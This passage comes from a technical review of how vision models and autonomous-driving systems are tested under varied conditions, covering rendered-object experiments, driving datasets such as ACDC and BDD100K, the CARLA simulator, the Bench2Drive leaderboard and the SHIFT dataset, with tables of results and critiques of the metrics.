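which is positive when the model is right. They then used regression to estimate how much each factor moved the margin. Camera distance had the largest effect on average across the 20 models they tested. Camera height had a curved effect, with a disproportionate loss at steep angles from above or below. Lighting mattered less.

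This ranking depends on the ranges the researchers chose. They moved the camera from one to eight units away, which can shrink an object's area in the image to about 1/64 of what it was. A narrower range would have made distance look less important. The same caution applies to light, which hardly mattered in the 2022 experiments but mattered a great deal in PUG. These results do not contradict each other, because the 2022 experiments varied the light's colour and PUG varied its intensity.

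### Photographing the simulated failures

A model might misclassify a rendered hammer only because the rendering looks unrealistic. Leclerc and colleagues checked for this by recreating rendered scenes in a real room, using three-dimensional models of the room and the objects in it. For each object, they picked five renderings that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They put the real object in the same place and orientation, used a phone app to line up the view, and photographed it.

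The network was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. It had succeeded on half of the chosen renderings, so unrelated results would have agreed 50% of the time. The simulator therefore predicted real failures far better than chance. Agreement was weaker for metal objects such as the hammer and drill, whose reflections are hard to model.

This evidence is unusually direct because the object and its position stayed the same in each comparison. However, it comes from one network in one room, and the researchers had measured that room and adjusted the objects' surfaces by hand. It also doesn't show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose equal numbers of successes and failures.

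### Realism and control

Rendering gives researchers closer control than photographs such as ObjectNet's, but rendering itself may make objects harder for models to recognise. Without fine-tuning, a CLIP model trained on 2 billion images recognised only 32% of the objects in the 2022 dataset in their usual settings, even though it had just 54 classes to choose from. ResNet-18 recognised 84% of ImageNet's photographs of bowls, but only 17.5% of the views of a rendered bowl on a plain white background.

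Image generators can also produce realistic images, but, as *PUG* points out, they sometimes ignore part of an instruction. A tester who asks for the same dog in a different room may also get a slightly different dog, so the factor labels are no longer certain.

The difference between the scores on two renderings is usually more reliable than either score alone. If a bowl's surface looks slightly artificial, the flaw is there before and after the bowl turns, so much of its effect cancels out. This fails when the flaw's effect depends on the factor being tested. A badly modelled metal surface may look acceptable in dim light but wrong in bright light, and a test of lighting would then measure the renderer's error. Engineers have developed separate measures of how faithful driving simulators' images are.

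Repeating a test at several levels of realism can help find such mistakes. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes a design that starts with plain coloured spheres and changes the shape, light, colours or floor. It then replaces the spheres with scanned household objects under lighting captured from real places, keeping the cameras and object centres in the same positions. A result that holds at every level is less likely to come from one renderer's quirks.

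### Recent tests of vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. *BYO-Eval* (2025) tests them on scenes rendered in Blender, a free graphics program, with controlled blur, light and camera position. In one set of images, models count between one and four items at five levels of blur. On a sample of 80 images, answers to the real and synthetic versions correlated above 0.9 for six of the eight models. That supports using rendered images to compare conditions, but it does not show that the error rates match, because a correlation can be high even if one set is consistently easier.

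In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can detect a person and identify what the person is doing. They rendered one person at a time, at three distances, from eight directions and four heights, and at four times of day. They chose the distances by pixels per metre at the person's position, following a video-surveillance standard for what a human viewer can make out. At 23 metres, each metre spans about 44 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall is about 75 pixels high.

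The team also accounted for scenes in which nobody could see the person. Human annotators judged whether the person was discernible in 2,000 images, and a classifier trained on their answers labelled the remaining night images. A model is therefore not penalized for missing someone whom a human viewer would probably miss too.

In 2026, Yee and colleagues tested 16 openly available vision-language models, one commercial model and YOLO11x, a conventional object detector. They report that pixel density and viewing conditions affected performance more than model size did. Several small open models did better than the larger commercial one and were much more robust than YOLO11x at long range and in low light. Distance and darkness still weakened the vision-language models, and choosing a larger model did not reliably help. The rendered people stand alone in a desert, in an open field or on a wharf,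 which isolates the effect of distance but leaves out the parked cars and crowds that hide pedestrians on a real street.

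## ACDC and the shortage of bad weather in real driving data

Recordings of real streets include the parked cars and crowds that rendered test scenes often leave out, but most contain very little bad weather. The table shows the share of images with each of four difficult conditions in five widely used driving datasets. Time of day and weather are separate categories, so an image of a rainy night counts under both.

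| Dataset | Where the cars drove | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mainly German | 0% | 0% | no heavy snow | no dense fog |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 11.6% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Waymo Open | three US locations | 9.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| BDD100K | New York and San Francisco | 40.4% | 6.9% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

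The rain and night shares for nuScenes come from the dataset's own paper, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). The percentages for KITTI, Waymo Open and BDD100K are approximate and come from a comparison in *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, Ji and colleagues, 2024). Tu and colleagues put rain in nuScenes at 21.9%, and their weather categories for BDD100K cover only 81% of its images. Some of the rest may have the "undefined" weather tag that *Robust Onion* (2026) reports in BDD100K. Cityscapes shows daytime streets in spring, summer and autumn. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) mentions some overcast skies and wet roads in it, but no intense weather.

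To test a model on rain, an evaluator also has to know which images show it. The BDD100K team tagged every image with its weather, type of scene and time of day (*BDD100K*, 2018). nuScenes gives this information in a written caption for each scene, which might end with "parked cars, rain". Sarker and colleagues list no weather categories for KITTI or Waymo Open. Such labels would not be useful in KITTI, because its weather doesn't vary.

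Even a very large dataset can have too few images of a particular condition to test a model on. Only 13 of the 10,000 images in BDD100K's validation set are foggy, so *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left fog out of its tests on BDD100K. If a model were right on 90% of foggy images, an accuracy estimate from 13 of them would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

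### Why the recordings favour fair weather

Recording teams can choose their routes and hours, but they have to wait for the weather. KITTI's recordings come from one mid-sized city, in daytime and on sunny days, according to *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Caesar and colleagues tried harder to get variety, planning drives by day and night and in sun, rain and cloud. They then picked 1,000 scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, partly for their weather and lighting. Their dataset still has no snow or fog, and one of its two cities is Singapore, where it doesn't snow. In Zenseact, a dataset recorded in 14 European countries, snow and fog each make up only about 2% of the data.

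Weather also changes slowly, so extra frames from the same drive add little variety. Each nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and has about 40 labelled moments, so the dataset's roughly 7,800 rainy moments come from only about 194 scenes. All 1,000 scenes come from 84 drives. Rain is scarcer in Waymo Open, where only about seven of the 1,150 scenes (0.6%) are rainy. BDD100K instead has object labels for one frame from each of 100,000 videos, which gives more independent examples for the same number of labelled images.

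Labels are expensive, especially for *semantic segmentation*, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. BDD100K has pixel labels for only 10,000 images. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) checked these images by hand for *ACDC* and found 23 with fog, 345 taken at night, 213 with rain and 765 with snow. Night images made up about 40% of the BDD100K images with boxes drawn around objects, but only 3% of those with pixel labels.

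Bad weather makes labels less certain. An annotator may not know where a snow-covered road ends and the pavement begins, or whether a dark patch is a wall or a hedge. According to Sakaridis and colleagues, BDD100K has serious labelling errors because its annotators used the same procedure for bad-weather images as for clear ones. A model that labels such a patch correctly could then score lower because the recorded label is wrong.

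### Recording the same streets twice

Sakaridis and colleagues designed ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, to address both the shortage of images and the unreliable labels. They drove around Switzerland for several days with a GoPro camera, mostly in towns but also on motorways and country roads. They recorded fog, night, rain and snow on separate drives, so the fog drives took place in daytime without rain or snow. The team kept only the stretches where the condition was intense.

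They chose 4,006 images from these recordings, 1,006 taken at night and 1,000 in each of the other conditions. Images from the same drive had to be at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, which limits near-duplicates. Each condition has 400 training images, 100 validation images (106 for night) and 500 test images. The three sets come from different places, so a model cannot benefit from having been trained on images of a test street. The team published the training and validation labels but withheld the test labels, so developers submit their models' predictions to a website for scoring.

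For every bad-weather drive, the team drove the same route again in clear daylight. They then used the camera's GPS readings to match each bad-weather frame with a clear one. If the readings are p₁, p₂, … on the first drive and r₁, r₂, … on the second, the matching algorithm chooses a partner A(i) for each reading i so that the total distance

|p₁ − r_A(1)| + |p₂ − r_A(2)| + …

is as small as possible, while A(i) never moves backwards along the route. Without that restriction, a car that passed the same junction twice could have its first pass matched with its second, when it may have faced another way. The algorithm finds the best match one reading at a time. The lowest total for the first i readings, if reading i pairs with clear reading j, is the distance between those two plus the lowest total for the first i − 1 readings with partners no later than j.

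The two photographs show the same place from roughly the same position, but they do not line up pixel by pixel. *BTSeg* (2023) calls the alignment approximate. Cars and pedestrians have also moved between the two drives, so nobody can simply copy labels from the clear image to the foggy one.

### Labelling what people can barely see

The annotators labelled each bad-weather image in two stages. First they worked from the image alone and left blank any pixel they could not classify with certainty. Then they looked at the matching clear image and the original video, filled in what they could and corrected mistakes. In one snowy image, they labelled a blank area "road" after the clear image showed what lay under the snow. They left the remaining doubtful pixels blank, and these are not used in training or scoring.

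A second file, the *invalid mask*, marks every pixel whose label changed between the two stages. Across ACDC, 85% of pixels kept their first label, 7.5% got a new one in the second stage and 7.5% stayed blank. The mask therefore shows what a person could recognise in the bad-weather image alone and what they could work out only with help.

This took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours for the whole dataset. That is around seven years of full-time work for one person. Sakaridis and colleagues do not report the financial cost.

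ACDC also uses the mask to test whether a model's confidence is lower where the image is unclear. The score rewards low confidence on masked pixels and penalises it on clear ones. DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation model at the time, scored 67.8% with its own confidence values, which was worse than the 70.0% it scored with full confidence assigned to every pixel. With the human mask in place of its confidence, it scored 73.3%. This is a serious weakness if a driving system relies on the model's confidence to decide when to slow down.

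### The original fall in accuracy

The usual score for semantic segmentation is *mIoU*, or mean intersection over union. For one class, such as car,

IoU = pixels correctly labelled "car" ÷ pixels that the model or the annotator labelled "car".

If the annotator and the model each mark 100 car pixels, and 80 of them overlap, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, of which there are 19 in both ACDC and Cityscapes.

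HRNet, one of the best models in 2021, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes but only 35.3% on ACDC when trained on Cityscapes alone. An older model, DeepLabv2, fell from 65.1% to 38.0%, so HRNet's 15-point lead in fair weather became a 2.7-point deficit on ACDC. HRNet could handle both datasets when Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on them together, scoring 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC.

The weather may not explain the whole fall, because Sakaridis and colleagues used a different camera for ACDC than the one used for Cityscapes, and mounted it behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow. Location should contribute little, since they point out that both datasets come from central Europe. ACDC's first release had no labels for the clear-weather images, so nobody could measure how well a model trained on Cityscapes did on them.

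Another of their experiments suggests that this matters. DeepLabv3+ scored 42.0% on snow after training on Cityscapes and 63.5% after training on ACDC's 400 rain images. A model may learn something useful about snow from rain, but it would also learn about the camera and the Swiss roads from any ACDC images.

### Recent results by condition

The table compares the 2021 scores with more recent ones. All figures are mIoU.

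| Model and training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, Cityscapes only | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| HRNet, all ACDC conditions | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| SegFormer-B5, Cityscapes only | 69.2% | 40.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| SegFormer-B5 with Hybrid-TTA | 74.2% | 45.5% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| REIN, Cityscapes and clear ACDC images | 83.5% | 57.8% | 78.7% | 77.0% |
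| REIN, all ACDC conditions | 85.5% | 62.1% | 82.4% | 82.5% |

The SegFormer results come from *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adapt a model to new images as they arrive, without labels. Hybrid-TTA, the best method in the survey's comparison, improved the model by about 5 to 6 points in each of the four conditions. Two older methods made it slightly worse in all of them.

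*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports the REIN scores, which are the highest in the table for fog, rain and snow. REIN was tested on ACDC's validation images and HRNet on its test images, so REIN's lower night score isn't evidence that models have become worse at night, or that they have improved.

REIN's first row also helps to separate the effect of the weather from that of the camera, because the model had already trained on ACDC's clear images. It scored 78.6% on clear validation images, about the same as in rain and only 1.6 points more than in snow. At night it scored 21 points less than in clear conditions, and training on all the conditions recovered only about 4 of those points. For a strong model already trained on images from the same camera and region, darkness is a much bigger problem than the kinds of daytime rain and snow in ACDC.

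The comparison isn't exact, since the images for each condition come from different streets. REIN scored about 5 points higher in fog than in clear weather, probably because the foggy streets were easier to label rather than because fog helps. A fairer test would compare each foggy image with its paired clear-weather image.

The efficient model described in *LiDSeg* (2026) also did worst at night, scoring between 54.9% and 56.0%. According to the paper, fog, rain and snow scatter and weaken light in similar ways across the colour channels, so the same kind of correction helps with all three, but darkness does not fit that pattern.

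Some methods use ACDC's training images without their labels to adapt a model trained in one set of conditions to another, which is called *domain adaptation*. In 2021, the best of eight such methods raised DeepLabv2's overall score from 38.0% to 45.7%, less than the 47.1% DeepLabv2 reached after training on just 100 labelled ACDC images. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9% on the same test set, though with a stronger underlying model. *ICM* (2026) reports gains mainly in fog and snow, and suggests that its method may work less well on very dark images, where a model may confuse the sky with trees.

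### Which mistakes the average hides

Because mIoU gives every class the same weight, a mistake about the sky counts as much as one about a pedestrian. HRNet's results by class, after training on all of ACDC, show how much this can matter:

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.2% | 72.1% | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| Bicycle | 38.9% | 57.3% | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| Sky | 98.3% | 82.7% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
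| Truck | 72.3% | 18.8% | 73.8% | 71.8% |

The average score is lowest at night, but HRNet did worst on people and bicycles in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues saw similar results with DeepLabv3+ and suggest that the loss of contrast in fog matters most for small, distant objects. Part of the deficit at night comes from low scores on sky, which matters less to a driver. The very low truck score accounts for only 2 or 3 points of the deficit. A developer who used the averages to decide what to collect next would choose night images, although foggy ones might do more for cyclists.

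### What the recordings cannot control

ACDC has only one broad level of severity for each condition, because the team discarded the milder stretches. Testers can use it to measure how well a model performs in ACDC's fog, but not how thick fog must become before the model starts to miss cyclists. That would require the same scene at several known fog densities.

The matched pairs come close to changing only the weather, but traffic, sunlight and sometimes the position of the camera change too. Recording more often would not remove these differences. Tu and colleagues describe Ithaca365, a dataset recorded repeatedly along the same 15-kilometre route over a year and a half. It shows the same streets in more conditions, but the other road users still differ on every drive.

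ACDC also leaves out combinations of difficult conditions by design, since each drive has only one. *BTSeg* describes a separate test set, the ACG benchmark, that partly fills this gap with 922 images from four other datasets, including some of rain at night. But its creators could only select from existing images, so they could not balance the combinations or add missing ones.

The ACDC team could not safely stage a dangerous event, such as a child running into the road in fog, and recorded whatever traffic they met. Even if such an event had occurred, the images would only allow an open-loop test, in which the driving system's decisions don't affect what happens next. Such a test could not show whether the car would have braked in time.

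## CARLA, a driving simulator with adjustable weather and traffic

In a simulator, testers can choose the weather and repeat a street with the same traffic, which removes several of the limits that the ACDC team faced on real roads. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simulator that has become the most widely used for closed-loop driving tests. It is open source, so anyone can run or change it.

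### How the server and client work together

CARLA runs as two connected programs. The *server* holds the town and runs it on Unreal Engine, the game software that also produced PUG's images. The *client* is a Python program that links the server to the driving system under test. They repeat four steps throughout a drive:

1. The server renders what the car's cameras would see and sends the images to the client, along with the car's speed and position.
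2. The client passes this information to the driving system, which chooses a steering value from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and throttle and brake values from 0 to 1.
3. The client sends those values back to the server.
4. The server moves the car and all other road users forward by a fraction of a second.

The client also sends the settings for each run. In the 2017 version, these were the number of vehicles and pedestrians, the position and type of each camera, a weather preset, and a seed. The seed is a number that determines where other road users start and how they behave, so reusing it repeats the same traffic.

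The weather presets combine midday or sunset light with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. The simulator can also vary fog and the colour of the sun and sky. The main text of the 2017 paper gives the number of combinations as 18, but its supplement lists only 14 presets, none of them named for fog or night. Because the code is open, users can change the values behind a preset.

### Why the labels cost almost nothing

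The server stores the position and shape of every object it draws, so for any camera image it can render a matching one in which each pixel's value gives the object's class. The 2017 version had 12 classes, including road, vehicle and pedestrian. The server can also render an image that gives the distance to each surface. These labels take little extra computing, whereas ACDC's annotators needed 3.3 hours per image. The labels also remain exact in weather that would prevent a person from labeling the image accurately.

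Researchers have used CARLA to record whole datasets, including SHIFT and nuCarla. *nuCarla* (Qiao, Cao and Liu, 2025) copies the format of nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, with 1,000 scenes of 40 labelled moments each. Each scene uses one of 14 weather presets, drawn at random, so the presets are about equally common. If these are CARLA's 2017 presets, six of the 14 are rainy, so about 43% of nuCarla scenes would be rainy, compared with 19.4% of nuScenes scenes.

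nuCarla also includes 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles among the 125 road users in each scene, because both are scarce in nuScenes. The detector BEVFormer has an average precision of 0.618 on cars in nuScenes but only 0.398 on bicycles. Each nuCarla scene has only one kind of weather, so although the dataset balances weather across scenes, it doesn't show the same moment in both sun and rain.

Even these labels needed some work, because the server lists every road user in the town, including those hidden behind buildings. A detector trained on the full list would learn to report cars that no camera could see. Qiao and colleagues added cameras that give each object its own pixel value and kept labels only for the visible objects. They also found that parked cars and unattended bicycles in the ready-made maps were part of the scenery and had no labels. They removed these objects and rebuilt the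 simulator, so nuCarla's streets have no parked cars.

### Rerunning one scene in the rain

Suppose a tester wants to know how heavy rain affects a driving system. The client places the car at a chosen spot, adds 30 other vehicles and 50 pedestrians, and sets the random seed to 7. It sets a cloudy midday sky with no rain, then records images, commands and collisions while the system drives 200 metres. The client then resets the server with the same settings and changes only the rain. Switching from a "clear" preset to a "hard rain" preset would isolate the effect of rain less well, because the presets also differ in cloud and puddles.

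In the first images from the two runs, every object is in the same place and the labels match pixel for pixel. If the perception model detects a cyclist in the dry image but not in the wet one, the rain must be the cause. ACDC's paired photographs could not establish the cause as firmly.

However, the two runs may soon diverge. If the system brakes half a second later in the rain, the car behind it will also react later, and the cameras in the two runs will no longer show the same scene. The tester can still compare how the drives ended, which measures the rain's total effect on driving. To get matched images throughout, the tester can run an open-loop test, in which the car follows a fixed path in both runs and the tester checks only what the perception model detects.

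A single pair of runs is weak evidence, so the tester would repeat the comparison from many starting points, with many random seeds and at several levels of rain. CARLA's settings, as described in 2017, change only how the rain looks, so a test of stopping distances would also need to change the tyres' grip.

### The 2017 experiment

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used CARLA to compare three kinds of driving agent:

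- *Modular pipeline:* a neural network segments the image, hand-written rules choose a path, and a controller follows it.
- *Imitation learning:* a network learns to copy human drivers from about 14 hours of recordings.
- *Reinforcement learning:* a network learns by trial and error from rewards for progress and penalties for collisions or leaving the lane, over about 12 days of simulated driving.

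The agents trained in one town and faced four tasks: driving straight, making one turn, navigating across town, and doing the same among cars and pedestrians. The researchers tested them in the training town and a new one, under four weather conditions from training (clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime after rain) and two new ones (cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset). They report running 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and set of weather conditions, or 400 per agent.

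The table gives the success rates for the easiest and hardest tasks:

| Agent and task | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, straight | 98% | 100% | 92% | 50% |
| Imitation, straight | 95% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| Reinforcement, straight | 89% | 86% | 74% | 68% |
| Modular, traffic | 77% | 89% | 24% | 44% |
| Imitation, traffic | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
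| Reinforcement, traffic | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The new town lowered success rates much more than the new weather did. Averaged over the four tasks, the imitation agent succeeded about 88% of the time in both the training weather and the new weather, but only 59% of the time in the new town. The modular pipeline fell from 84% to 50% in the new town and did better in the new weather than in the training weather. Routes in the new town were shorter, so longer routes can't explain the decline.

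Figures such as 77% and 95% cannot come from 25 episodes, because those would give multiples of 4%. The researchers may have run 25 episodes for each weather condition. Even with 25 episodes in total, the standard error would be at most 10 points, too small to explain the imitation agent's 45-point loss in traffic.

The researchers attribute this result to the agents having trained in four kinds of weather but only one town. That supports training on varied data, but it doesn't show that weather generally matters less than location. Both new weather conditions were mild and similar to the training weather, and the experiment didn't include fog or night.

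The effects of the new town and the new weather also interacted. On the straight task, the modular pipeline lost 6 points in the new town and none in the new weather, but it lost 48 when both changed. Its perception network failed repeatedly in that combination.

To succeed, an agent only had to reach its destination within the time the trip would take at 10 km/h, and collisions did not count as failures. The imitation agent hit another car about every 0.6 kilometres when driving in traffic in the new town.

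### The CARLA Leaderboard and Bench2Drive

The CARLA Leaderboard later gave researchers a common set of routes and scoring rules. According to *PlanT 2.0* (2025), the first version's scenarios were too simple, and systems could drive slowly or ignore stop signs without a penalty. Leaderboard 2.0 required higher speeds and added harder situations.

Jia and colleagues (2024) built *Bench2Drive* on Leaderboard 2.0. It has 220 short routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. The main measure is the driving score, which for one route is

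driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty for each infraction.

Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60, hitting a pedestrian by 0.50 and running a red light by 0.70. A system that finishes the route but hits one car therefore scores 60. The success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

Early results were poor. UniAD and VAD, two well-known systems that go from camera images to a planned path, succeeded on about 16% and 15% of the routes. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, reran eight systems on all 220 routes, and five of their results show how far the field has come:

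| System | Information used | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | cameras | 37.6 | 11.0% |
| Orion | cameras | 75.3 | 51.1% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 87.7 | 71.2% |
| TFv6 | cameras and lidar | 94.5 | 85.9% |
| PDM-Lite | exact positions from the simulator | 96.6 | 91.2% |

PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules and doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. In late 2025, Qiao and colleagues still reported a wide gap between it and every learned system in their comparison. TFv6 has since closed most of that gap. In June 2026, the public *Bench2Drive* standings listed AlignDrive first at 89.07 but did not include TFv6.

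A driving system that scores well on short routes can still fail on long ones. If it handles each situation correctly 86% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will get through 20 in a row only about 5% of the time. On longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with long routes, *CLEAR* (2026) reports that all the earlier methods in its comparison failed every route. Extra reinforcement learning improved the results considerably.

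### Why a good open-loop score can mislead

Open-loop tests are much faster than closed-loop ones. A common open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this error with closed-loop driving scores for seven systems. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 and the highest score, 65.9. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and score, though the figures in their table give −0.14. With seven systems, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

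One reason is that small errors can accumulate only in a closed loop. Another is that copying the recorded driver may require little understanding of the scene. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration. Drivers usually carry on much as before, so speed and acceleration are enough to predict the next few seconds, but not to tell when the car must stop for a pedestrian.

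Other open-loop measures may be more useful. NAVSIM tests a four-second plan against recorded traffic and checks whether the car would collide, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight systems, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's driving score. The progress measure alone reached 0.83, but the collision measure reached only 0.45, partly because every system scored above 97% on it.

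SafeDrive had the best collision record of the eight but ranked only fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the Bench2Drive scoring rules they used leave slow driving out of the driving score. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the rules in the same way. The choice of rules matters, since Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 without the speed penalty and 65.9 with it.

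### Systems tuned to the benchmark

A driving system can also do well in CARLA by relying on features of the test. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, traced much of the progress on CARLA to two such shortcuts. Systems returned to their lane by steering towards the next point on the route, which the benchmark supplied. They also slowed down when unsure whether to go or stop, because they predicted an average of the two.

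Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a related problem in Bench2Drive's default controller, the program that turns a planned path into steering. The controller sometimes replaced the system's own steering with an angle towards the next route point. On a ten-route subset, UniAD scored 53.4 with this replacement and 19.8 without it, while VAD scored about 52 either way. A car that ignored its sensors, kept a constant speed and steered towards the route points scored 48.6. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's drop is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. TFv6 did not use this controller.

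The scoring formula can reward bad driving. If parked cars block the road 40% of the way along a route, an agent that stops scores 40, while one that scrapes past and finishes scores 60. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) observed this in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, using a corridor closed by two parked cars. An agent that pushed through averaged 52.2, and agents that stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. To correct this, they vary one measured factor, such as the corridor's width, and establish whether the car should proceed or stop at each width, so that an agent gets credit only for the right decision.

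*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how much driving systems depend on familiar scenes, using 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that does not appear in standard CARLA, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. On the changed routes, the success rates of seven learned systems fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their rates on the familiar routes. SimLingo's fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. A rule-based program that the team had adapted to the new situations had a success rate of 95.3% on the changed routes, so nearly all of them were drivable.

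The size of the loss depended on the kind of change. The four strongest learned systems coped fairly well when they had to slow down for an unfamiliar animal or a defaced stop sign. They did much worse when they had to respond in an unfamiliar way, such as by waiting at a completely blocked road. When a wall printed with a picture of a road stood across the lane, all four systems' scores fell from near-perfect to zero.

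Unrealistic images do not explain all of these failures. The model PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. In one test, it steered around roadworks perfectly but scored zero when there were no traffic cones, only the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to react to the usual arrangement of cones instead of a blocked lane. *PlanT 2.0* attributes such errors to the small range of obstacles in CARLA's standard scenarios and to training on an expert that drives too predictably.

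### Limited worlds and varying results

CARLA had two towns in 2017, and nuCarla uses nine maps. Nine is still few, given how much performance fell in a new town. Systems evaluated on Bench2Drive are usually tested in the same towns they trained in, so *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes it as a "training" benchmark. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested on a larger, 100-square-kilometre map, and nuCarla reserves two maps for testing.

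Artists also have to make every object by hand. nuCarla has 23 types of car but only three types of bicycle, so thousands of labelled bicycles add much less variety than one might expect from their number. The software that controls other road users is simple. In the 2017 version, drivers kept to their lanes and obeyed lights and speed limits, which left out much of what makes real traffic dangerous. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replied that users could plug in more advanced controllers.

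*DriveE2E* (2025) brings traffic recorded by roadside sensors into CARLA, along with digital copies of the real junctions. Simulators learned from recordings also generate the images. But if the other cars only repeat their recorded paths, they can't respond when the tested car does something new.

Results can also vary from run to run, even with the same seed, because a small difference in the car's behaviour changes how other traffic reacts. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore averaged three runs with different seeds. Published driving scores for SimLingo on Bench2Drive range from 85.1 to 87.7, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The limited number of routes adds further uncertainty. With 220 routes, TFv6's success rate of 85.9% has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

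Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary first step, though they accept that good results there do not prove that a system will drive well on real roads. This standard is reasonable for systems trained in CARLA, which should at least handle small changes to the simulated world they were trained in. It is less convincing for a system trained on real recordings, which might fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial.

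## SHIFT, a simulated dataset that measures decline as conditions worsen

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) supplies the graded conditions that ACDC lacks. It contains more than 70 hours of driving recorded in CARLA with known amounts of cloud, rain, fog and daylight. All 2.5 million frames have labels for several tasks, including detecting objects, segmenting the image and estimating distance, so a tester can see whether the same weather affects every task equally.

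### Fixed conditions and gradual changes

Most of the dataset consists of 4,250 sequences of 50 seconds, each with fixed conditions. The team's software picked each sequence's time of day, weather, number of vehicles and number of pedestrians at random, with each option equally likely. Six times of day, nine types of weather and three levels each of vehicles and pedestrians make 486 combinations, with about nine sequences each on average. Two of the nine weather types are foggy, so about 22% of these sequences have fog, compared with 0.1% of the images in BDD100K.

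This balance removes accidental links, such as one between rain and light traffic. Each sequence starts from a random state with its own traffic, so the balance does not produce matched pairs like ACDC's. Clear and foggy scores can be compared fairly on average over many sequences, but not frame by frame.

Some of the weather types also change several things at once. Even the lightest rain comes with 70% cloud, puddles and a trace of fog. These amounts are settings on CARLA's own scales, not physical measurements such as visibility in metres, so a tester can use them to rank conditions by severity but can't match them to real weather. On the darkest nights, the sun is only 5 degrees below the horizon, which would still be twilight on a real street.

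In another 600 sequences, the conditions change during the drive, from day to night or from clear weather to rain, fog or overcast sky, and then back again. In the foggy ones, the fog setting rises from 0 to 30 in the first fifth of the change and from 30 to 90 in the rest. A tester can plot a model's score against this setting to find the point at which it begins to fall. Most of these drives last 40 seconds, but 80 are ten times as long and 20 are a hundred times as long, so the tester can also compare sudden and slow changes. (The text of the paper gives a total of 5,250 sequences and one of its tables gives 4,850. Only the second figure equals 4,250 plus 600.)

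The data is less varied than the number of frames suggests. Training a segmentation model on 50 times as many frames from the same drives raised its score only from 62.6 to 62.9 mIoU. A detector improved more, from 40.6 to 48.4 mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it finds objects while avoiding false detections.

### The cost of each condition

Sun and colleagues trained one model for each task on clear daytime images and tested it in other conditions. The weather tests took place in daytime, and the dusk and night tests in clear weather. Higher scores are better in the first two rows, and lower ones in the last two:

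| Task | Clear day | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 83.6 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 54.6 | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| Object detection (mAP) | 46.9 | 41.1 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 15.4 |
| Distance (error) | 9.6 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| Motion between frames (error in pixels) | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 2.43 | 4.17 | 8.85 |

Night was the worst condition for every task, but the relative effects of rain and fog depended on the task. Rain cut the segmentation score by 35% and the detection score by 12%, while fog cut segmentation by 25% and detection by 55%. If a developer measured only one of these tasks, their choice of task would determine whether rain or fog seemed the more urgent problem.

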